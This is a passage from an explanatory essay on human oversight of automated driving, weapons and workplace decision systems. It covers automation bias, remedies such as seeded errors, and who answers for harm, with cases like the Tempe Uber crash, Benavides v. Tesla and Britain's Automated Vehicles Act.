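Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the way George and colleagues measured it. With shared control, they stopped the clock when the driver began to push against the automation, and with traded control, when the driver took over the steering. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it was defined the same way for both, and the advantage on that measure was much smaller. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university's community, and they could neither brake nor hear a warning. The researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation, not as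 a general finding about drivers.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who reacted later tended to report more control over the car, perhaps because a late correction has to be bigger and so feels more like the driver's own action. Overseers' reports of feeling in control are therefore not a reliable measure of whether they are in control.

### What discourages people from overruling

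These experiments leave out most of the pressures of real work, such as the pace of military operations. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which analyses data to help identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, an American corps had used the system to do with twenty people what took a targeting cell of more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. Software may save that time without reducing the thought given to each target. But once everything else takes minutes, an officer who spends an hour checking a target is clearly delaying the strike.

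Orders can also make the veto irrelevant. If procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an unbiased officer can approve a wrong target just by following them. Commanders also decide how certain an identification has to be before a strike. Kahn and colleagues think that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted, and that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Training officers to be more sceptical would do little about a threshold that their commanders set.

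The main problem for drivers is boredom. A person who only monitors becomes less vigilant, and some drivers in the steering study said they felt less responsible on straight roads or in light traffic. But the study can hardly have measured the effect of boredom, because each trial lasted about 103 seconds and every automated trial contained a failure. A driver on a real motorway may go months without seeing a failure.

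Reviewers of decisions about workers are more likely to be short of time. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says overseers are often on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Overruling usually takes longer than approving, because the reviewer has to find a reason and perhaps defend it. An hourly target for files reviewed therefore discourages overruling, even if nobody intends it to.

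Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from overruling the software. If a reviewer reinstates a courier who then commits fraud, the manager will want to know who overruled the software. A courier whose wrongful dismissal is confirmed may never complain, and any blame falls partly on the software. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first.

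Psychologists have also found that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act, so the default probably matters. An operator on the loop allows an attack by doing nothing, while one who must approve the shot has to act. If operators expect to be blamed mainly for what they do, they are less likely to stop a wrong attack when the weapon fires by default, and less likely to authorise one when it needs their approval.

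### Remedies

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been told that a model could lead them to discriminate followed it as much as others followed the fair model. This is discouraging, because a warning is the simplest remedy. Fixing the model helped more, at least with gender discrimination.

Wilson and colleagues tested a form of bias training by having half the participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the other half take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status, and some companies use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the effect may be small or absent.

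#### Recording one's own judgment first

Rules can require reviewers to decide before they see the software's recommendation, so that they have to look at the evidence and have their own answer to compare with the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments decided first, so those experiments can't show how much this helps. It isn't enough on its own, though, because members of the public still switched to a wrong answer in 18% of the easier rounds where the advice was wrong.

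In the American hiring experiment, participants saw the candidates and the recommendations together, and they agreed with the AI much more closely. This fits the idea that deciding first protects people's judgment, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is only weak evidence. A fair test would give two groups the same files and show only one group the recommendation from the start.

Recording a first judgment also leaves evidence. If a reviewer first decided to keep 50 couriers, then reversed all 50 decisions after seeing the score and gave no new reason, an investigator has good grounds to doubt the review. However, the method takes too long for a crew with ten seconds to identify a missile.

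#### Seeded errors

An employer can mix files with known mistakes into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The employer should also include files known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer could pass the test by rejecting more files.

Fifty seeded mistakes are enough to distinguish a reviewer who checks from one who approves everything. If a reviewer catches 30 of them, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Seeding also makes mistakes less rare, which might keep reviewers more alert. The steering study planted failures in much the same way, but doing so on a public road or in a live air-defence system would be irresponsible, so drivers and weapons crews would have to face them in simulators and exercises. Seeding can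 measure how well people catch mistakes, but none of the experiments on aircraft, hiring or steering tested whether regular seeding makes people better at overruling the machine.

#### Protection and incentives

It is too early to know whether the Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers will lead them to overrule more often or more accurately. The interviews with European professionals suggest that legal protection alone may not change much, because participants identified with their employer's interests and did not mention being threatened. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes, but the experiment didn't test them.

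Incentives have slightly more evidence to support them, from the larger payments in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. An employer could reward reviewers for accuracy on seeded files, as long as it counted both kinds of mistake.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. A reviewer who catches almost nothing may then be worse than no reviewer, if the agency would not have used the algorithm without one.

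Green would replace this with *institutional* oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan through a democratic process.

The main reply is that overseers perform badly under bad conditions, which organisations can change. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) reach this view in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* after examining accidents and incidents involving Teslas, airliners and air-defence systems, and they recommend better training, design and processes. The experiments offer some support. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, drivers who shared the steering left more time before a collision, and higher pay reduced overreliance in the mazes.

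This is a good answer to the claim that people *cannot* oversee algorithms, but a weaker one to the claim about legitimacy. Better selection and incentives cost money, and a company that only needs to show it has a reviewer has little reason to pay for them. Uber told the Amsterdam court that people had reviewed its deactivations, and it took a legal challenge to establish how limited that review was for three of the drivers.

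The two positions are closer in practice than they look. If better conditions do produce useful overrides, an agency or employer should be able to show this before relying on the overseer, as Green asks. It could run the same files with and without human review and publish both error rates. His demand for democratic approval goes further, because showing that a reviewer is accurate doesn't show that a government should be using the algorithm at all.

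## Who answers when a supervised system does harm?

When an agency defends a faulty algorithm by pointing to its human reviewer, as Green fears, it also shifts the blame to that reviewer. Overseers may deserve blame if they had the time, knowledge and power to intervene and didn't. If they lacked any of these, someone else should probably answer for the harm. Philosophers and social scientists have described two problems with assigning responsibility in such cases. Sometimes nobody can rightly be held responsible, and sometimes the wrong person is.

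### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which states how the machine will behave. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

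Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after the sale. He imagines a Mars vehicle that records images of the terrain it crosses and how hard each stretch was, then uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer implemented a suitable algorithm correctly. The choice of route depended on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars, so neither person had enough control to be responsible for it.

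The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons in a paper also called *Killer Robots*. He asks who is responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, and considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. Nobody can punish a machine. An army could insist on blaming the officer, but Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

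Neither argument deals adequately with the decision to use the machine. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do may still know that it is unpredictable, and can usually choose another weapon or call off the attack. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn if it didn't adequately advertise the dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safe alternative. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people.

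Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone in a prestigious office could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, including what nobody could predict. That person would at least have a strong reason to insist on thorough testing. But they would be like a loan guarantor, who has to pay if the borrower defaults despite not being guilty of anything. Such an agreement can settle who is liable for the harm without showing that anyone deserves blame for it.

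### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for cases where people blame the nearest operator of an automated system for a failure that operator barely controlled. She argues that the operator can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that this protects the technology and the people behind it rather than the person inside.

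One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A jammed valve was draining the cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring filter problem. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but thinks the focus on those mistakes hid the role of designers, managers and regulators.

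She opens her paper with a more recent case, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, whose legal consequences were still unclear when she wrote.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

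| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, never on a collision course | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; the car plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
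| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; the system detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified it, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

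#### The suppressed braking

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if this would prevent the crash. If hard braking would only make the crash less severe, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually.

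This choice probably made a large difference to the speed of the impact. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced its speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. The real figure would have been higher, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber also limited how abruptly the system could apply them.

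The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

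#### The operator and the company

Records from Vasquez's phone showed that she was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

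NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. NTSB also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg, who had taken drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient. NTSB's job is to explain accidents, and it doesn't assign legal blame.

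#### Who was punished

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so a neighbouring county reviewed the case. In a March 2019 letter, its attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Shepardson and Somerville (2019) reported that the letter also recommended further investigation of Vasquez. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019).

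Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

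Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger for herself, and she had working brakes and enough time to use them. She deserved blame, but so did the engineers and managers whose decisions had made the crash more likely, and they faced no criminal penalty.

The crash isn't a good example of Matthias's gap either, because the car's failure to avoid Herzberg came from its design rather than from something it had learned on its own. People had designed it to suppress braking and hadn't planned for pedestrians in the middle of a block, although Uber's operators sometimes met them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Several people were each partly responsible, and the criminal case dealt with only one of them.

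### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had engaged Autopilot earlier, but he was pressing the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking, according to Expert Institute.

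Tesla argued that it never intended Autopilot to replace the driver's judgment and attention. In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm to Benavides's parents and Angulo at $129 million, and Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending.

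The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. The limit would reduce them to about $128 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That reason is weak because the jury's percentages of fault divide the compensation, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. A company can behave very badly yet cause only a third of the harm. The foundation also denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible, which is a more serious objection if the evidence supports it.

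### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In both American cases, deciding who should answer took years of legal proceedings. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle much of this before a car goes on the road. Regulators may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must also have a company that answers for how it drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or software developer.

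The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person who could take over driving. While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They keep other duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to drive. If the car issues a transition demand, the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, so a person who ignores the demand may be liable for what happens after that.

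If an authorised car drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer pays victims without waiting for proof of fault, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

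The immunity wouldn't have covered Vasquez or McGee, because neither car would have qualified as self-driving. Uber's car was a prototype that needed constant supervision, and McGee's was a level 2 car. The Act therefore protects people whose cars no longer need watching, while those who supervise less capable systems are still responsible as drivers, even though they are more likely to become moral crumple zones. The Act does help them indirectly by banning marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

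The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of taxi and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026.

### Command responsibility

Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. Generally, the commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, known of the crimes, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them.

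Commanders can't escape responsibility simply by avoiding bad news. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers commanders who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The statute of the International Criminal Court goes somewhat further and covers military commanders who "should have known" in the circumstances.

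The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A weapon has no intentions, so it can't be guilty of one. Suppose a weapon mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher in a kind of dust storm that nobody had tested it in. The commander had no information pointing to that mistake and has no offender to punish afterwards. But a commander who knew that the weapon couldn't recognise ambulances, and sent it to a street full of them, might be directly guilty of a war crime, so the doctrine wouldn't be needed.

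After the first such accident, the commander knows that the weapon can fail in a dust storm, so sending it into another one would be much harder to excuse. The law is therefore better at assigning responsibility for repeated failures than for first ones.

Many accidents will involve no crime. For example, the American investigation cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they violate the law of armed conflict, but a reasonable mistake may not be a violation.

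The same problem is growing with software that only recommends targets. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to approve a target from a system they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". They have command responsibility for the strike, but Australia has published no standard for how they should check such a recommendation. A commander in that position may not know enough to make good use of the authority to refuse.

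Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes moving commanders' deliberation ahead of the operation. She borrows from medicine, where patients can record what treatment they would want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would work with a weapon in simulations, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones, and then authorise particular future actions in an "advance control directive". A commander who had seen the weapon fail in a simulated dust storm could hardly claim ignorance later. But commanders still wouldn't know about behaviour that no simulation revealed, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

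### The employer answers, whoever clicked

In workplaces, the responsible party is usually easier to identify. A dismissal ends a contract between the worker and the employer, so it is the employer's act whether a manager or a program initiated it. Employers are also generally liable when their staff discriminate in the course of their work. Data-protection law holds the company responsible too, so the Dutch authority fined Uber, not its reviewers or engineers, over its automated deactivations.

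Workers therefore have someone to sue even when the software is unpredictable, and they don't need to find a person who both understood it and meant them harm. They still have to show that the dismissal or the use of their data was unlawful.

Employers generally remain liable even when they buy the software from another company. In 2024 an American federal court let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers. The ruling gave applicants another company to sue without excusing the employers. Subcontracting, as in food delivery, is a bigger obstacle to holding an employer liable.

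A moral crumple zone can still form inside the company. After compensating a courier, a platform might discipline the reviewer who confirmed the dismissal, even if its targets gave the reviewer only a few minutes to check the file. The Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers should help those who overrule the software, but it is less clear whether it would help someone who approved a wrongful dismissal because they had too little time to check it.

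### What each field must record

Any of these people can answer properly only if investigators can find out what happened. The three fields require quite different records.

| Field | Required record | What it helps establish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Regulation 157 requires times of activation, transition demands and suppressed inputs; the new global rules add images | Who was driving and what was ahead | Why the designers chose that behaviour |
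| Weapons | Directive 3000.09 requires auditable methods and documentation | How the military built and tested the weapon | What the weapon detected in a particular attack |
| Work | The Platform Work Directive requires written reasons; the AI Act will require employers to keep logs for at least six months | The stated grounds and the software's output | Whether the reviewer seriously considered another outcome |

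A US Senate bill would add records of target selection for weapons. Similarly, The Cove's article proposes a review after each strike to record which model recommended the target, the model's confidence level, what checks people made and whether there were doubts about the training data. Headquarters would then look for patterns across units.

The person affected by a decision receives the written reasons for it and can point out what is wrong, but written reasons are also the easiest record to produce after the decision has been made. A car's log is harder to tailor to a preferred explanation, but a victim's family may need an expert to read it. Records of a military strike may stay secret, so the people best placed to dispute them may never see them.

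### Does a log make anyone answerable?

The data from the Tempe crash were strong evidence. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The logs also recorded the changing classifications and the suppressed braking, which no witness could have seen.

Yet traceability also requires a person who understands the system and knows that others may rightly hold them to account, and a recording can't provide that understanding after a crash. Even a clear record of who was in control doesn't settle who should answer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a finding that a driver whose car hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had fully pressed the accelerator. That matters a great deal to a claim that the software caused the crash. But McGee had also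 overridden part of his car's automation with the accelerator, and the jury in his case still found Tesla one-third responsible.

Records improve traceability more if someone has to review them before anything goes wrong. Uber already had video of its operators. If a particular supervisor had been responsible for watching a sample each week, that person could have discovered the phone use and would have had to answer for ignoring it.

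Companies can record people's decisions as well as machines' actions. Uber, for example, could have required a named manager to sign the decision to remove the second operator, listing the risks and how the company would check that the remaining operator stayed attentive. The manager would have had to think about those risks beforehand, knowing that he or she would answer for them.

But a signature can also make the signer a moral crumple zone. If the manager had no power to refuse, or didn't know that the car suppressed emergency braking, the form would lead investigators to the wrong person. Before relying on a signature, they should find out whether the signer had the power to refuse and knew enough to have a reason to do so.

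## Why do the three fields ask different things of the human?

A signature shows real control only if the signer could have refused, and the three fields differ in how much power they give the person in charge. The table lists the main requirements and who must meet them.

| Criterion | Weapons | Driving | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops, or asks its operator (US directive; binds US forces). No minimum time to think | The car normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds after a transition demand (Regulation 157; binds manufacturers) | The platform answers a complaint within two weeks (Platform Work Directive; binds platforms where national law has adopted it). No minimum time per file |
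| Understanding | Certified training and a clear interface (US directive; binds US forces). Understandable use and effects (UN report; not binding) | The car shows its status and warns of its limits (Regulation 171; binds manufacturers) | The reviewer is competent and considers all relevant data (guidelines on GDPR Article 22; the article binds companies, the guidelines don't) |
| Veto | Operators can end an engagement by a supervised weapon, and every weapon has deactivation procedures (US directive; binds US forces) | A level 2 driver can override at any time (Regulation 171; binds manufacturers). A level 3 car may suppress a dangerous input (Regulation 157; binds manufacturers) | The reviewer has authority to change the decision (the same guidelines). Only a human suspends or dismisses (Platform Work Directive; binds platforms where adopted) |
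| Traceability | Auditable methods and documentation (US directive; binds US forces). Accountability provisions (UN report; not binding) | A recorder holds at least 2,500 entries (Regulation 157; binds manufacturers) | The worker gets written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect (Platform Work Directive; binds platforms where adopted) |

Driving has the most precise binding rules, probably in part because of trade. Carmakers want common rules because countries accept each other's approvals, while an army doesn't need another country's approval to use a weapon. The binding rules in the weapons column come from one government, which can rewrite them. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a weapon that fails an American review today could pass a later one if the policy changes.

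### What the human is there to do

Trade doesn't explain why the rules give the human such different powers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (*Humans in the Loop*, 2023) argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated decision without working out what that person is supposed to do. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who make it expect the person's strengths to make up for the machine's weaknesses, and overlook the new problems of combining the two.

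In one of their examples, a captain's choice of more human control made a ship harder to steer. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer *John McCain* put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without noticing. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

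Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human, and the powers a person needs depend on the role. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. In Michigan, a state system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the comparison suggests that reviewers caught a lot of errors and still missed far too many.

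Someone whose role is to give reasons needs to know how the machine reached its decision, but doesn't need the power to change it. A clerk who can explain a refusal accurately helps the applicant challenge it, even if only a court can reverse it. The danger is that people may find a decision more acceptable because a human explained it, even if the explanation is false.

What dignity requires is harder to define. One view is that letting a machine make a serious decision about people treats them as objects, so a human must decide. A weaker view is that dignity requires things a human can provide, such as a hearing and attention to individual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues note that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision, while a defendant awaiting sentence may have such a claim even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better than the judge.

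A person can also be there to carry liability. An organisation that only wants a "moral crumple zone", someone to take the blame when the system fails, only needs that person to be present.

A person can also slow a process down. A regulator could require human approval of individual trades to curb high-frequency trading, and this would slow trading somewhat even if the humans approved every trade. The remaining roles are to take over when the machine fails, to show that someone has done something about a risk, to preserve a job, and to help users deal with the machine.

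These roles explain much of the table. Driving rules require a person mainly to correct errors and to take over when the system fails. Once a car can do both itself, there is little reason to keep a driver, since hardly anyone thinks passengers have a right to a human at the wheel. Human slowness, which may calm a market when people trade, also makes a driver more likely to crash.

Weapons raise objections that better technology doesn't settle so easily. Someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill will object to an autonomous weapon even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Slowness can also be useful, because weapons that react to each other within seconds could start a war that neither government intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control would tie the pace of attacks to human reaction times, with an exception for some defensive weapons.

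In decisions about workers, the human reviewer has to find errors and give reasons, and a worker may also want a hearing for its own sake. More accurate software would leave fewer errors to correct, but a courier who loses an account would still want to know why.

### Whose mistake it is, and whether anyone can undo it

The fields also differ in who suffers from a mistake. Drivers already have a motive to be careful, because their own mistakes can hurt them. Commanders and workplace reviewers usually harm strangers when they make mistakes, so the rules for both have to create that motive.

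Workers can dispute the facts behind a decision about them, but a pedestrian can't correct a car's software, and a person whom a weapon has mistaken for a soldier can't contest the mistake before the strike. A military reviewer therefore has to find the evidence of that mistake without help from the person who may know it best.

An employer can usually reverse a mistake about pay. If software underpays a courier by €40 and the platform pays the difference two weeks later, the courier has lost little, so it is reasonable to let the software decide and have a person review complaints. Nobody can reverse a military strike, so any human judgment has to come beforehand. Driving mistakes can be just as final, but a car can often slow down when the situation is unclear.

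The fields differ in how reversible their decisions are, but each includes both reversible and irreversible ones. A courier suspended for two weeks loses half a month's income and may miss the rent, and back pay a year later won't undo an eviction. A weapon that jams a radar for ten minutes may do less lasting harm than that suspension. The severity of a decision is therefore sometimes a better guide than its field to when a human should step in.

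### Two American approaches

Mikolaj Firlej and Araz Taeihagh compared American rules on weapons and vehicles from 2012 to 2018 in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. They found that the Pentagon required designers to leave room for human judgment, while the states, which wrote most of the specific rules for automated cars, focused on whether the car was safe and treated the human driver mostly as a temporary backup. A state might require a car to stop safely after a malfunction or to record data before a crash, but not to preserve anyone's ability to exercise judgment.

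State laws at the time differed widely on whether a car needed a human driver, and New Jersey's didn't specify. Illinois and Connecticut required someone in the driver's seat who was ready to take over, Florida didn't require anyone, and California accepted an empty seat if the car had a link to a remote operator. Firlej and Taeihagh thought California's approach resembled the Pentagon's, because it required both a reliable design and a person who could intervene as a last resort.

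The Pentagon's rules were easier to set aside, though they sound stricter. Under the 2012 directive, according to Firlej and Taeihagh, a senior official could waive both the testing requirements and the operator's ability to end an engagement if the military need was urgent. Only the legal review always applied. The 2023 version requires testing even after a waiver. Their study used only public documents, and some rules of engagement are secret, so commanders may have faced tighter limits than it could show.

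Their comparison also shows that the directive gave operators the ability to intervene without explaining when to use it. An operator with very little time to cancel an attack would have even less time to consider the target if they also had to work out when to intervene.

### Rules that vary with the target and the setting

The United States has argued at the UN that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. This is true, but it doesn't follow that each country should choose its own level. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, propose an international rule under which the level varies. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

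1. A human selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a human can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, but only if people could still prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, someone could still be held criminally responsible, and humans still made the decisions about human life.

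In their later paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini write the exceptions as if-then rules. The conditions concern what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. One rule runs, in substance:

If a weapon only defends against objects and the setting is sufficiently structured, humans must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it.

This is level 4, and it would suit a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A weapon that hunts for people in an empty desert would need approval for each attack, because a human should check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Weapons that loiter, learn or work in a swarm are harder to predict, so they should normally have more human control.

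Level 5 would be unlawful unless the limits on place and time were so tight that a human had in effect chosen the targets. A salvo of missiles fired at one line of tanks would meet that condition. Israel's Harpy NG would not, because it can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, and a mobile radar might move next to a school during that time.

Armed forces have sometimes set a similar limit themselves. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself, within an area its operator had set. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

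The if-then rule gives a plausible result for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Although the system was defending against missiles, the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so the setting was hardly structured and automatic mode would not have qualified. But requiring approval for each shot made the Patriot too slow for many ballistic missiles, so a state that expects them would want a broader exception, and the dispute would then be over what "sufficiently structured" means.

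Devitt raises a more basic difficulty, that it seems paradoxical to develop autonomous weapons and then limit their autonomy to meet a requirement for human control. This is less of a paradox than it looks, because a defensive weapon at level 4 keeps most of the speed for which the navy bought it, just as a fast car is still useful in a town with a speed limit. Politics is a bigger obstacle, because the default would bind a state until the others agreed to an exception, and in 2026 governments could not even agree to negotiate binding rules.

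On the road, what the human must do already depends on conditions. A level 3 driver may look away if the motorway has a barrier and no pedestrians. Employment law could similarly let software correct small pay errors alone but require a human decision before a suspension.

### Written reasons for a strike

Another way to test the differences is to apply a requirement from one field to another that doesn't have it. Platform workers, for example, have a right to written reasons. An army can't send its reasons to a target before attacking, so it would have to give them to someone else, such as a military lawyer, an independent investigator or, later, a court.

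The officer would write down what the object was, which information made it a lawful target, how much civilian harm to expect, and what evidence besides the software's output supported the attack. An officer who could write only "the system marked him" would have to notice that this isn't a reason. The rule would also slow officers down. If each set of reasons took five minutes to write, 36 targets would take three hours, which is less than half a working day.

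The requirement wouldn't work for every attack. An air-defence crew with ten seconds to respond can't write anything, though a commander could record beforehand why the battery is in automatic mode and when that should end. With a fully autonomous weapon, the commander could explain why it was searching a valley for tanks, but nobody could give a human reason for attacking a particular tank. Filling in the form would make that clear before the launch.

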